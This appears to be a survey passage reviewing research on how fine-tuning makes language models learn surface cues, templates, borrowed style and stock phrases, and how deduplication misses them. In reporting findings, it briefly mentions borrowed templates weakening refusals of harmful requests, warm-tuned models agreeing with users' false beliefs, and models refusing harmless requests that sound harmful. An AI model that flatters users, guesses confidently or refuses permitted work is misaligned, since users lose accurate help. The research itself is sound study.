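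A cue can be a grammatical pattern rather than a particular word. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studied syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech that recur often in a text. "Where is Paris located?" begins with an adverb, a verb and a name, as do thousands of other questions.

A template becomes a cue when a dataset phrases each subject in its own way. Shaib and colleagues call a template *t* spuriously predictive of a subject *d* when p(t | d), its frequency within the subject, is much higher than p(t), its frequency in the whole dataset. Suppose that 4% of the questions in a dataset are about geography, and that 40% of those use a pattern found in only 2% of all questions. By Bayes' rule, a question with that pattern is about geography with a probability of

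p(d | t) = p(t | d) · p(d) / p(t) = 0.40 × 0.04 / 0.02 = 0.80

A model could therefore make a good guess at the subject from the grammar alone.

To measure how far models rely on such patterns, Shaib and colleagues wrote each prompt in five versions:

- **Exact:** the wording used in training, such as "Where is Paris located?"
- **Synonyms:** "Whereabouts is Paris situated?"
- **Antonyms:** "Where is Paris undefined?"
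- **Random words with the same parts of speech:** "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"
- **Paraphrase:** "Can you tell me where to find Paris?", which keeps the meaning but changes the grammar.

They fine-tuned OLMo 2 models of three sizes on 21,606 examples built from Wikipedia facts, such as a place's country or a person's occupation. Each kind of fact had its own deliberately vague sentence pattern. For example, the sentences about countries said that a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" a country. The models then had to complete facts in the usual pattern or in one borrowed from another subject. The table gives the accuracy of the instruction-tuned models, with the usual pattern first and the borrowed one second.

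| Version of the prompt | 1B model | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Exact | 93% → 42% | 92% → 51% | 94% → 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% → 40% | 91% → 43% | 93% → 42% |
| Antonyms | 90% → 41% | 90% → 49% | 93% → 56% |
| Random words | 24% → 25% | 22% → 27% | 13% → 24% |
| Paraphrase | 53% → 44% | 75% → 63% | 84% → 50% |

With the exact wording, a borrowed pattern lowered the models' accuracy by 41 to 54 points. Antonyms in the usual pattern barely lowered it, which Shaib and colleagues take as a sign that syntax can override meaning. The results with random words complicate that conclusion, because accuracy fell to between 13% and 24% even though the parts of speech were preserved. Grammar alone was evidently not enough, and the models seem to have needed a recognisable sentence.

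The vague wording also makes the drop hard to interpret. A person has an association with a birthplace, an occupation and a native language. If one sentence pattern always went with birthplaces in training, a model is right to answer that pattern with a birthplace. When the prompt uses the pattern for musical genres instead, it doesn't indicate that the researchers still want the birthplace. The experiment is convincing evidence that models learn which pattern goes with which kind of fact, but weaker evidence that the pattern would mislead them about a clear question.

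Shaib and colleagues also tested finished models, using tasks from FlanV2. They couldn't see which templates each item had appeared with in training, so they sorted the templates for each item by the model's results. If a model answered an item correctly with a template's exact wording, they counted that template as familiar for the item. Otherwise, they counted it as belonging to another subject. In a task that involved labeling the sentiment of tweets, they replaced words in the templates with synonyms and left the tweets unchanged. OLMo-2-7B scored 85% with familiar templates and 48% with the others, GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%, and Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% with both.

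This way of sorting makes a drop very likely, whatever its cause. A model that fails on one wording will often fail when a synonym replaces a word or two, perhaps because the item is hard or the template is confusing. The groups may also have been very small, since all of Llama-4-Maverick's scores on the tweets are multiples of a sixth or a ninth. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative, because OLMo was the only model they could confirm had trained on these datasets. They also report that borrowed templates can make some models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

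### Instructions that never change

The clearest case of a model ignoring its prompt comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. Earlier researchers had found that models trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did badly when the instructions changed, while models trained with reinforcement learning (RL) did better. They concluded that "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, suspected that the prompts caused SFT's poor results. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,981 Sokoban positions, each paired with the best move. Every training prompt called the moves up, down, left and right, but the test prompts renamed them, for example as 1, 2, 3 and 4.

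Qwen and Llama both solved over 90% of the puzzles with the original names and none with the new ones. In another test, the prompt gave the new names but the game accepted only the old ones. Qwen solved 93% of the puzzles and Llama 90%, so both were still playing well but answering with the old names regardless of the prompt.

The loss function helps explain this. "Write *up* when up is the best move" and "write the prompt's name for the best move" give the same answer to every training example, so the loss is the same for both rules, just as shape and location both fit the star and moon pictures. The models could use the new names in the tests at first, but fine-tuning gradually removed that ability.

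To make the instructions matter, Lin and colleagues named the four moves with random words in each training example and defined those words in the prompt. They also tried demonstrations that included written reasoning. The table gives Qwen's success rates.

| Training demonstrations | Original names | Letters | Numbers | Mixed symbols |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed names, answer only | 98% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
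| Varied names, answer only | 91% | 92% | 89% | 84% |
| Fixed names, with reasoning | 100% | 73% | 80% | 22% |
| Varied names, with reasoning | 100% | 97% | 98% | 100% |

With varied names and no reasoning, Llama's score on the new names rose from zero to between 85% and 91%. A card game that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to 24 gave similar results. In the fixed prompts, jacks, queens and kings were always worth 10. When they were worth 5 in the test prompt, Llama solved none of the problems after training on fixed prompts, but 64% after training on prompts with varied values.

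Varied prompts taught the models to read the instructions but did little for the underlying skill. When the face cards were worth 12, a value absent from training, varied prompts raised Qwen's success rate only from 7% to 9%. In Sokoban, varied names lowered its success rate on a larger board from 64% to 53%. The published figures are also somewhat optimistic, because Lin and colleagues chose which stage of training to report by its average score on these same tests. That choice can't explain a jump from 0% to around 90%, though the jump was seen in only two tasks and two models.

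### Garbled instructions

Other ways of varying the prompt help much less. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, damaged the instructions in a mixture of 122,806 demonstrations by deleting, shuffling, replacing, inserting or misspelling words, but left the answers unchanged. They fine-tuned small and large versions of Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1, varying the share of damaged instructions from none to all, and tested them on clean and damaged prompts.

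When every test instruction was damaged, training on fully damaged instructions raised Llama-70B's score on MMLU, a broad exam, from 71.4% to 72.8%. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Qwen-7B's score rose from 50.6% to 53.8%, but it had been 54.9% before any fine-tuning. Of the other six comparisons on these two tests, five showed gains of less than a point and one showed no gain. The results on a third test, GSM8K, look unreliable. Qwen-7B scored 80.6% with clean instructions, 12.6% with a quarter damaged and 44.6% with all damaged.

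Llama-8B trained on instructions with all the words shuffled did about as well on clean tests as the same model trained on intact instructions. Alajrami and colleagues suggest that the model can often infer the task from the rest of the input.

These gains were small, probably because scrambling an instruction didn't change the right answer, so a model could ignore the instruction and still succeed. In Sokoban, where the gains were large, renaming the moves did change the answer, so a model that ignored the prompt got it wrong. The instruction data was also far more varied to begin with, and the main tests included worked examples that showed the model what to do.

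### Shortcut or reliable signal?

Two of these groups judge much the same behaviour in opposite ways. Shaib and colleagues suspect that a model relies on syntax when it answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", while Alajrami and colleagues call a model robust if it answers correctly despite a scrambled instruction. Both can be right, because people make typing errors and it is useful for a model to guess what they meant. Guessing becomes a fault when it overrides something the user has clearly said.

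Relying on a fixed format can be reasonable. If a company's software always sends reviews in the same template, a model that treats the template as a request for a sentiment score is using a reliable signal. Some annotation artifacts also carry real information. Gururangan and colleagues point out that the word "animal" often marks a true hypothesis partly because a dog is an animal, and that deleting such examples could stop a model from learning this. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the choice of intended rule depends on the observer.

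Relying on a cue is a failure when the cue stops predicting the answer where people use the model, and the model still follows it over clear content. The models failed this way on Sokoban, where they ignored the new names stated in the prompt. Giving a high score to a complaint that mentions ambiance is the same kind of failure. The vague Wikipedia sentences are a poor test because they contain too little content to contradict the pattern.

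Testing whether a model has learned the template or the task requires examples in which the template doesn't predict the answer, and these can be difficult to design. *CausalFlip* (2026), a benchmark on cause and effect, pairs its questions so that a model that matches them by meaning should answer wrongly. Because models might still exploit patterns in the phrasing, the benchmark also has a second version that rewrites the questions as statements to judge true or false.

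### Larger models and reasoning models

Model size made no clear difference within the range Shaib and colleagues tested. With borrowed patterns, the 1B model's score dropped by 51 points, the 7B model's by 41 and the 13B model's by 54.

Larger models may be easier to correct. After teaching models the ambiance cue, Africa and Mani trained them further on their own answers, using five methods meant to make a model's answers more consistent with each other. In models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, this barely changed reliance on the cue on average. In two 70B models, it reduced reliance by an average of 25.5 points. That result comes from ten runs, with one random seed per model, and it doesn't show that large models learn the cue less readily.

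Written reasoning seems to help, but only partly. With fixed names, adding reasoning to the Sokoban demonstrations raised Qwen's success from zero to 80% when numbers stood for the moves, but only to 22% with mixed symbols. Llama gained less, reaching 43% with numbers. The reasoning may help by letting the model restate what each name means before it chooses a move. Reward-based training after a short round of SFT gave Qwen 69% with numbers and 55% with mixed symbols, well below the 98% and 100% it reached through SFT on varied names with reasoning.

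The length of training can also change the conclusion. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained on long reasoning traces first got worse at tasks from other fields, then recovered and improved, so a short experiment can make SFT look worse than it is. In the Sokoban runs with fixed names and no reasoning, however, success with the new names typically rose briefly and then collapsed to nearly zero, which a short experiment would have missed.

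## Can a fluent, well-formatted answer hide a missing skill?

A student model trained on a stronger model's answers may learn the stronger model's style without its knowledge, because the same layout and phrasing recur in thousands of answers while most facts appear in only a few. People who judge the student's answers may then overlook the missing knowledge, since a fluent, orderly answer looks like a competent one. The claim about training and the claim about judges need separate evidence.

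### Models that imitated ChatGPT

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) looked for both problems in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two of Meta's LLaMA base models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, most of which users had shared online. About 70 crowd workers compared the fine-tuned models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. The workers rated roughly 70% of the best fine-tuned model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

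One question was how two reinforcement learning methods, actor-critic and REINFORCE, differ. ChatGPT and the imitation model both gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary that began with "Overall". ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the imitation model's was completely wrong. For example, it described REINFORCE as using a separate critic for each action, when the standard version has no critic.

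Results on tests with known answers differed sharply from the ratings. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 7B LLaMA model scored 17% before imitation training and 10% after it. The 13B model fell from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Scores on a broad exam and a programming test did not improve either, however much imitation data the models received, but they did improve with a larger base model.

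The models' style, in contrast, moved steadily towards ChatGPT's. The last column of the table compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, so its scores are roughly the best an imitator could get.

| Similarity to ChatGPT | LLaMA, untuned | 20M tokens | 150M tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Adds a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
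| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

Some of the drop in Natural Questions scores may come from answer format. The test gives credit only for an exact match, so a model trained to answer in paragraphs can lose points even when its answer contains the right fact. When Gudibande and colleagues trained on 6,000 synthetic examples in the style of the test, scores rose to 22% and 27%. They take this as evidence that imitating a single task works, but the examples also trained the models to give short answers. Still, no test result came close to supporting the crowd workers' verdict, and GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as theirs.

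### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

Also in May 2023, *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) drew a more optimistic conclusion from a similar view of fine-tuning. According to its superficial alignment hypothesis, a model's knowledge and abilities come almost entirely from pretraining, the stage that produces a base model, and later training only teaches the model which of its known formats to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for fine-tuning.

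Researchers fine-tuned a 65B LLaMA model on 1,000 demonstrations with varied prompts but consistently styled answers. They created this consistency partly through deliberate stock phrasing. A fifth of the answers came from the how-to site wikiHow, whose articles typically begin "This article...", and the researchers changed this to "The following answer...". Many of the answers they wrote themselves acknowledged the question before answering it. Early experiments suggested that this consistent format improved the model.

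Crowd workers found LIMA's answers at least as good as GPT-4's for 43% of 300 prompts, and at least as good as those of Google's Bard for 58%. A thousand examples can evidently produce an assistant that people like. But the same kind of ratings had made the ChatGPT imitators look better than they were, so these results are weak evidence about where LIMA's knowledge came from. GPT-4 agreed with the crowd workers nearly as often (78%) as they agreed with one another (82%), but this doesn't rule out a bias that people and GPT-4 share.

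### Which words does fine-tuning change?

Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, examined the hypothesis token by token. They fine-tuned five base models, with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters, on collections ranging from LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations to a mixture of 326,000. They used two methods. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter. Low-rank fine-tuning, known as LoRA, leaves each original matrix of parameters W as it was and learns a small correction to it:

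W′ = W + BA

The matrices B and A are long and thin. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, then at the rank of 8 that Ghosh and colleagues chose, B and A together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in W.

To find the words that training had changed, the researchers proceeded as follows:

1. The fine-tuned model writes an answer, always choosing its most likely token.
2. At each position, the base model receives the same prompt and the same answer so far.
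3. The researchers look up how the base model ranks the token that the fine-tuned model chose. If it comes first, training made no difference to the choice. If it comes below third, they call the token shifted.

After low-rank fine-tuning, the model usually picked the same token the base model would have picked. The two models' probabilities differed most in the first 5% of each sentence, which is the first token in a sentence of twenty. "However" and "typically" were typical of the words that shifted. Full fine-tuning changed words of all kinds throughout the sentence.

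Low-rank fine-tuning did not produce noticeably better models when the training data grew from 1,000 demonstrations to 52,000 or 326,000. GPT-4 rated a low-rank model trained on 1,000 demonstrations as more factual and more useful than a fully fine-tuned model trained on 326,000. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that low-rank fine-tuning teaches a model how to start its sentences, while the content still comes from pretraining.

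However, the comparison may understate the effect of a new opening. The base model predicts each token from the text that the fine-tuned model has already written, so the count of shifted tokens leaves out any effect that a new opening word has on the content after it.

### When borrowed style adds errors

After full fine-tuning on LIMA's long, detailed answers, LLaMA-2-7B also wrote long, detailed answers. The detail was accurate when the model had enough knowledge of the subject. When it didn't, it often began with correct facts and then added made-up ones to fill out the answer.

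To test whether length was responsible, Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 shorten the training answers and fine-tuned the model again. Four experts found fewer invented facts in the new model's answers, and its scores for factuality and helpfulness rose, though the answers had less depth. The shorter answers are better for users, but they also give the model fewer chances to be wrong, so its knowledge may not have changed.

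Full fine-tuning also led models to copy content from the wrong demonstration. When asked what causes the northern lights, one model described good places to see them, which was the answer to a different question in its training data. Another model's answer about the longest and shortest English words included parts of demonstrations about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. Ren and Sutherland's analysis of learning dynamics allows for such errors, since training on one question also made the answers to other questions more probable.

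The experts traced 87% of a sample of false or unhelpful phrases to the training data after full fine-tuning, but only 13.9% after low-rank fine-tuning. They traced a phrase by looking for demonstrations about a similar concept, which relies heavily on judgement. A keyword from the faulty answer appeared in the supposed source only 61.6% of the time. The difference between the two methods is more convincing than the 87% figure, provided the experts applied the same standard to both.

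These findings concern general-purpose demonstrations. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that training on a specific subject or task might teach new skills. They did not study preference training.

### Answers without questions

If fine-tuning mainly teaches a model what answers look like, it should work even when the demonstrations contain no questions. Two groups tested this in 2024 and called the method response tuning. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed the prompts from LIMA and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the answers alone. An automatic judge preferred this model to a copy trained on both prompts and answers 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The untuned base model won 2.4% of its comparisons with the same copy.

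The base model could already match answers to questions. It gave the real answer to an instruction a higher probability than the answer to a different instruction in 80.4% of cases, compared with 77.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that base models still fail to respond because they give both answers a lower probability than text that isn't an answer. If so, training on answers of any sort would be enough to make the model give the right one.

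The training answers didn't have to be in a suitable style. Llama-2-7B won 22.9% of comparisons after training only on poems, although most of the test prompts called for something else, but it won just 2.1% after training on chess games. With three handwritten rules and no fine-tuning, the base model won 24.4%. The rules gradually made the end of the answer more likely, discouraged repetition, and changed the probabilities of 15 tokens, including "I" and "should". They contain no information about recipes, history or anything else a user might ask about.

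*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) found much the same with four other models. Human raters accepted 90% of the answers from response-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B. Models trained on refusals that included explanations, but not on the requests being refused, learned to decline unsafe prompts nearly as often as models trained on the requests as well.

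Training with paired prompts had some benefit. On instructions with several requirements, Llama-3.1-8B met 77% of the requirements after ordinary fine-tuning and 69% after response tuning. Models trained with paired prompts also formatted their answers better. In one example, the automatic judge preferred a numbered list of interview topics to a paragraph about similar topics.

Both kinds of training made Llama far better at answering people, but neither made it more capable by the usual measures. Its average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning fell from 59.9% before any fine-tuning to 56.2% with ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca, and to 54.1% with response tuning.

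### Measuring how much fine-tuning has to add

The superficial alignment hypothesis is hard to test while "knowledge" and "format" remain vague. In February 2026, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced these terms with a length. They ask how short a program can be if it has to make a given model reach a given score on a task:

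C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T, using θ, is at least δ }

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, T for the task, δ for the target score and P for the program. The program's length includes any prompt, compressed training examples or parameter changes it contains, but not the model itself or standard software libraries. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would require a very long program from scratch require only a short one when a pretrained model is available.

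No procedure can compute the true minimum. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore tried many programs and kept the shortest they found for each score, which gives an upper limit. They used three base models, SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B, and three tasks:

- **School-level maths (GSM8K).** The base models started at between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%.
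- **Translation from English to French.** A program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B's BLEU score from 22.6 to 34.4.
- **Following precise instructions (IFEval).** The models needed a little over 10 million bits, or about 1.25 megabytes, to reach their best scores.

545 bytes is too little to teach a model arithmetic, so Olmo 3 32B must have had most of the skill already. Its starting score was low because the lack of a suitable form hid this ability, which is the reverse of the original worry.

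These curves partly resolve an older dispute. Critics of the hypothesis had noted that scores often keep rising as developers add fine-tuning data, which seemed to contradict LIMA's success with 1,000 examples. Both findings can be true, because the first large gain may take very little information and the last few points a great deal. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) had reached a more sceptical conclusion about reasoning because it counted as superficial only what a model gains from changes to its output layer alone. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that changing this layer is an inefficient way to adapt a model, since it takes long programs and produces low scores.

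They also measured the effect of developers' own later training. Base Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score, but after SFT and the stages that follow it, going beyond about 10,000 bits barely improved the score. This supports the idea that fine-tuning makes existing abilities easier to reach. But the best scores also rose, in SmolLM3's case from 58.4% to 82.8%, which wouldn't be expected if fine-tuning did only that. Both models' later training data included GSM8K's training problems, so part of the rise may be specific to that test.

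Program length can't show whether the added information is about style. A few hundred bytes might encode a layout or an instruction to work through a problem in steps. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also decline to set a length below which a change counts as superficial.

### Is distilled reasoning a real ability?

Style and skill are harder to separate in reasoning traces, where a phrase such as "wait" often introduces a real check. Lippmann and Yang (*Style over Substance*, 2025) wrote synthetic traces that copied the structure and vocabulary of successful reasoning. Student models trained on these did about as well as those trained on real traces. Performance rose even when the researchers altered the synthetic traces to end in wrong answers.

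The students probably learned to write out their work and check it, which let them use knowledge they already had, since they can hardly have learned correct solutions from traces that ended in mistakes. If so, reasoning in that style is part of how the model solves the problem, and the style isn't hiding a missing skill. *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (Hu, Lu and colleagues) also reports notable gains in reasoning from fewer than 920 examples, which is easier to explain if the base model could already do much of the reasoning.

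*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) found direct evidence of such a switch. In the method studied, a student model learns from a copy of itself that receives extra information about each problem. When the copy also reasoned before answering, four Qwen3 students gained 7.6 to 28.9 points in the mode where they were supposed to answer directly. Shuffling the extra information changed the results by at most 2.15 points. The students had carried their reasoning habits into the direct mode, and in the most extreme case 69.9% of their outputs contained stray reasoning markers.

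A student model may copy the length of its teacher's reasoning without learning when length is useful. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models wrote more for problems that take people longer to solve. The average correlation was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.34 for six students distilled from it. It was 0.53 for instruction-tuned versions of the same models, so distillation seems to have made the students worse at matching their effort to the problem.

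The students averaged 90.0% across six kinds of problem, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary versions, and scored 96.4% instead of 83.9% on syllogisms. They solved more problems even though they spent their effort badly by human standards, so their answers don't fit the researchers' comparison to a cargo cult.

There is also a hint that student models copy more than the surface features of their teachers' answers. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) fine-tuned a 3B Llama model on a larger model's traces and found that the two models then concentrated their attention on more of the same key sentences than before. The check covered only 128 traces, and attention is weak evidence of how a model uses a sentence.

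Developers can't reliably choose good training traces by how polished they are. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* found that a strong model's polished maths solutions often received higher quality scores than a small model's own solutions. But training the small model on the polished solutions could leave it worse at maths, perhaps because their style was harder for it to learn.

### Wording that misleads about competence

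Expressions of doubt can become stock phrases too. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found that when a model doesn't know an answer, it tends to respond as its training examples did to other unfamiliar questions. This is probably because a model can't predict the particular answer to a question about something it has never come across, so it minimizes its training loss by predicting what such answers have in common. It will write a confident biography if those answers are all confident biographies of obscure people, and will default to "I don't know" if that is what they all say.

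Developers can use this to make a model more honest, by pairing unfamiliar questions with "I don't know" in the fine-tuning data. But the model then gives that reply when a question resembles those examples, which isn't quite the same as lacking the answer. It could say "I don't know" to an oddly worded question it can answer, much as it might refuse a harmless request that sounds harmful.

Hedges copied from a teacher model are even less reliable, because they reflect which questions the teacher could answer, regardless of which ones the student can. Gudibande and colleagues warn that imitating a better model may therefore train a weaker one to guess. Students trained on the output of reasoning models do seem to rarely decline questions they can't answer. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that they declined only 8.15% of questions about events after their training data ended.

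Automatic graders can also give credit for form, one of the weaknesses that *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) examines.

### Does a warm tone cause mistakes?

Researchers disagree about whether training a model to sound friendly makes it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models, including Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, to respond more warmly. According to Wu and colleagues' summary, error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warm models also agreed with false beliefs more often, particularly when the user sounded sad, but their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same.

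Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (October 2026) objected in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that fine-tuning on chat conversations may do damage whatever their tone. Ibrahim and colleagues had used 1,617 shared ChatGPT conversations, rewritten to sound warm. Shi and colleagues assembled 15,870 conversations and trained three models on warm versions of the answers and, as a control, on the originals. The table gives percentage scores on four tests that both groups used: TriviaQA (factual recall), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MASK (honesty under pressure) and MedQA (medical knowledge).

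| Model and training | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | MASK | MedQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 66 | 74 | 50 | 59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original tone | 64 | 65 | 34 | 57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, warm tone | 60 | 65 | 42 | 56 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 54 | 82 | 31 | 66 |
| Qwen3-8B, original tone | 49 | 73 | 63 | 63 |
| Qwen3-8B, warm tone | 45 | 76 | 65 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B), before | 49 | 73 | 68 | 68 |
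| DeepSeek-R1 (8B), original tone | 35 | 70 | 42 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B), warm tone | 44 | 71 | 57 | 59 |

Training on the original answers, without added warmth, lowered most scores. The warm version scored higher than this control in seven of the twelve comparisons, lower in four and the same in one. So in these models, the conversations themselves account for most of the drop in scores.

That explanation fits the earlier study less well. Training on the original answers also cut Llama's GSM8K score by 14 points and DeepSeek's by 27, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues' models kept their scores on standard benchmarks. Both groups fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, so model size alone can't explain the difference. But Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations, and their training may have caused a general loss of ability that Ibrahim and colleagues' did not.

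In their second experiment, Shi and colleagues built 4,803 demonstrations that matched the subjects of the tests. They wrote one set of answers in a warm tone throughout and another in a tone suited to each subject. Factual scores changed little this time. But after warm training, honesty on MASK fell by 23 points in Llama, 9 in Qwen and 13 in DeepSeek. With the varied tone, it fell by 8 points in Llama and 6 in DeepSeek, and rose by 20 in Qwen. The experiment used only 125 MASK questions and had no version with an unaltered tone. Shi and colleagues have shown that a drop after warmth training need not come from the warmth, but a uniformly warm manner may still make a model less willing to contradict people.

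### Scoring skill apart from style

To separate form from skill, a test needs answers that a program or an expert can check, and a score that measures correctness and ignores style. The scorer has to find the answer wherever it appears in the response, or it will penalise a model for being chatty, as Natural Questions may have done. The questions should also go beyond the subjects that the demonstrations cover.

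The base model needs to take the same test, with a short prompt that shows it what an answer looks like. Without that prompt, a base model may score 2.6% on problems it could mostly solve, and almost any fine-tuning will appear to teach it mathematics. A control model trained on the same prompts with plainer answers would show how much of any change comes from the style of the demonstrations.

Evaluators can score style separately from task performance, as Gudibande and colleagues did when they compared layout, length and tone. If a student model matches its teacher's style but does no better on the task than its well-prompted base model, it has learned little beyond that style. If it improves on both, it has either acquired a skill or learned to use one it already had, and it takes further tests to tell which.

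One such test changes the wording of the problems. Yang, Huang and colleagues note in *The Emperor's New Reasoning* that small models fine-tuned on maths are often brittle when the input changes, which raises doubts about what their benchmark scores measure. Another test, from *Beyond Imitation* (2026), gives a student model part of a correct solution, lets it continue, and records how often it reaches the right answer. Varying the length of that part indicates how much of the reasoning the student can do itself.

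## How are repeated phrases found in a dataset, and does deduplication catch them?

Developers routinely deduplicate their training data, but this mostly leaves stock phrases in place. Deduplication removes examples that are copies of each other, and ten thousand answers can open with "Certainly!" without any two being copies. Searching for the phrase itself works, as it did when OpenAI searched its fine-tuning data for mentions of goblins, but only if someone already suspects the phrase.

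### From identical texts to similar meanings

The simplest deduplication method deletes any example that exactly matches an earlier one. Software usually finds matches by computing a hash of each text, a short number that is the same for identical texts, and comparing the hashes. This method misses copies that differ by even one comma.

A second method finds long passages that two examples share, even if the rest of their text differs. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues joined all the examples into one long text and sorted its suffixes, which are the stretches from any position to the end. The sorted suffixes of "banana" are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Suffixes that begin alike end up side by side, so one pass through the list finds every repeated passage. In C4, a large collection of web pages, a 61-word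 passage about wedding design occurred 61,036 times.

Lee and colleagues counted only repeated passages of at least 50 tokens. In one of their datasets, made up of single news sentences, 90% of the examples were shorter than that, so the method could not have removed them even if they had been identical. It would also miss one-line refusals such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", which has about a dozen tokens.

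A third method finds near-duplicates, examples that overlap above a set threshold. It turns each text into the set of its short word or token sequences, often five tokens long, and computes the Jaccard overlap of the two sets:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This is the number of sequences the texts share, divided by the number of different sequences in the two together. Computing it for every pair would be slow, since 100,000 examples make about five billion pairs. MinHash estimates it instead:

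1. A hash function gives every sequence a random-looking number, and the software records the smallest number in each text.
2. Two texts have the same smallest number if the lowest-numbered sequence in their union belongs to both, which happens with probability J.
3. The software repeats this with many hash functions. The share of matches estimates J.
4. To save time, it sorts the recorded numbers into r groups of b numbers each, and compares two texts more closely only if they agree on at least one whole group.

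The probability that a pair reaches the closer comparison is

P = 1 − (1 − Jᵇ)ʳ

With the settings Lee and colleagues used (b = 20 and r = 450), MinHash has a 99.5% chance of flagging two documents as possible duplicates if their overlap is 0.8, a 30% chance at 0.7 and a 0.04% chance at 0.5. It is therefore good at finding long templates with a few changed details. For example, it matched two web pages advertising flights that differed mainly in the cities, countries and dates.

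Developers use the same method on fine-tuning data. The *Motif 2.6B Technical Report* (2025) describes removing near-duplicates with an overlap of at least 0.9. *TuneAhead* (2026), which tries to predict how well fine-tuning will go, suggests the same threshold and measures the share of all pairs that reach it. That share can understate how much of the dataset is duplicated. If a tenth of a dataset consists of copies of one example, only about 1% of its pairs are duplicates.

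A shared stock opener leaves two answers far below any such threshold. An answer of 200 tokens contains 196 overlapping five-token sequences. If two such answers share only a five-token opener, they have one sequence in common out of 196 + 196 − 1 = 391, or about 0.3%.

Deduplication can miss even identical refusals. Suppose two unrelated 30-token requests receive the same 12-token refusal, and the deduplication software joins each prompt to its answer before comparing, as *TuneAhead* does. The two examples share only 8 of their 68 distinct five-token sequences, or 12%. Comparing the answers alone would give 100%, but the software would then delete all but one of the refusals, along with the different prompts paired with them.

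The most abstract method compares embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It can match a paraphrase that shares no five-token sequence with the original. *CuraWeb* (2026) found that omitting this step lowered performance when training on web text, and attributed the drop to templated pages. But an answer about bread and an answer about tax differ in meaning even if they start with the same word. Software also commonly averages an embedding over all the tokens in a text, so a five-token opener has little influence on the result.

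Some methods are designed to ignore stock phrases. In *An Empirical Study on the Overlapping Problem of Open-Domain Dialogue Datasets*, Wen, Luo and Mou (2022) compared two exchanges by measuring the overlap between their prompts and between their replies, then keeping the lower figure. Two exchanges that shared only a generic line such as "hello" would not count as duplicates. This suited their goal of finding test questions that also appeared in the training data. They found that 23% of the test exchanges in one popular dataset and 34% in another were identical to training exchanges.

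### Counting the first words

The easiest way to find stock openers is to take the first one, three and five words of every answer, count how often each sequence occurs, and sort the list by count. That is enough to show that "Certainly!" is a dataset's most common opener, or that most reasoning traces start with "Okay".

As with the branching factor, the exponential of the entropy summarises the table in one number, the effective number of openers. This number is about 4.5 for the dataset in which "Certainly!" opens 60% of the answers and eight other openers account for 5% each.

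The effective number of openers can mislead if the dataset has many rare openers. If "Certainly!" opens 6,000 of 10,000 answers and the other 4,000 each open differently, the effective number is now 54, although the most common opener is as common as before. It is better to report the share of the most common opener as well.

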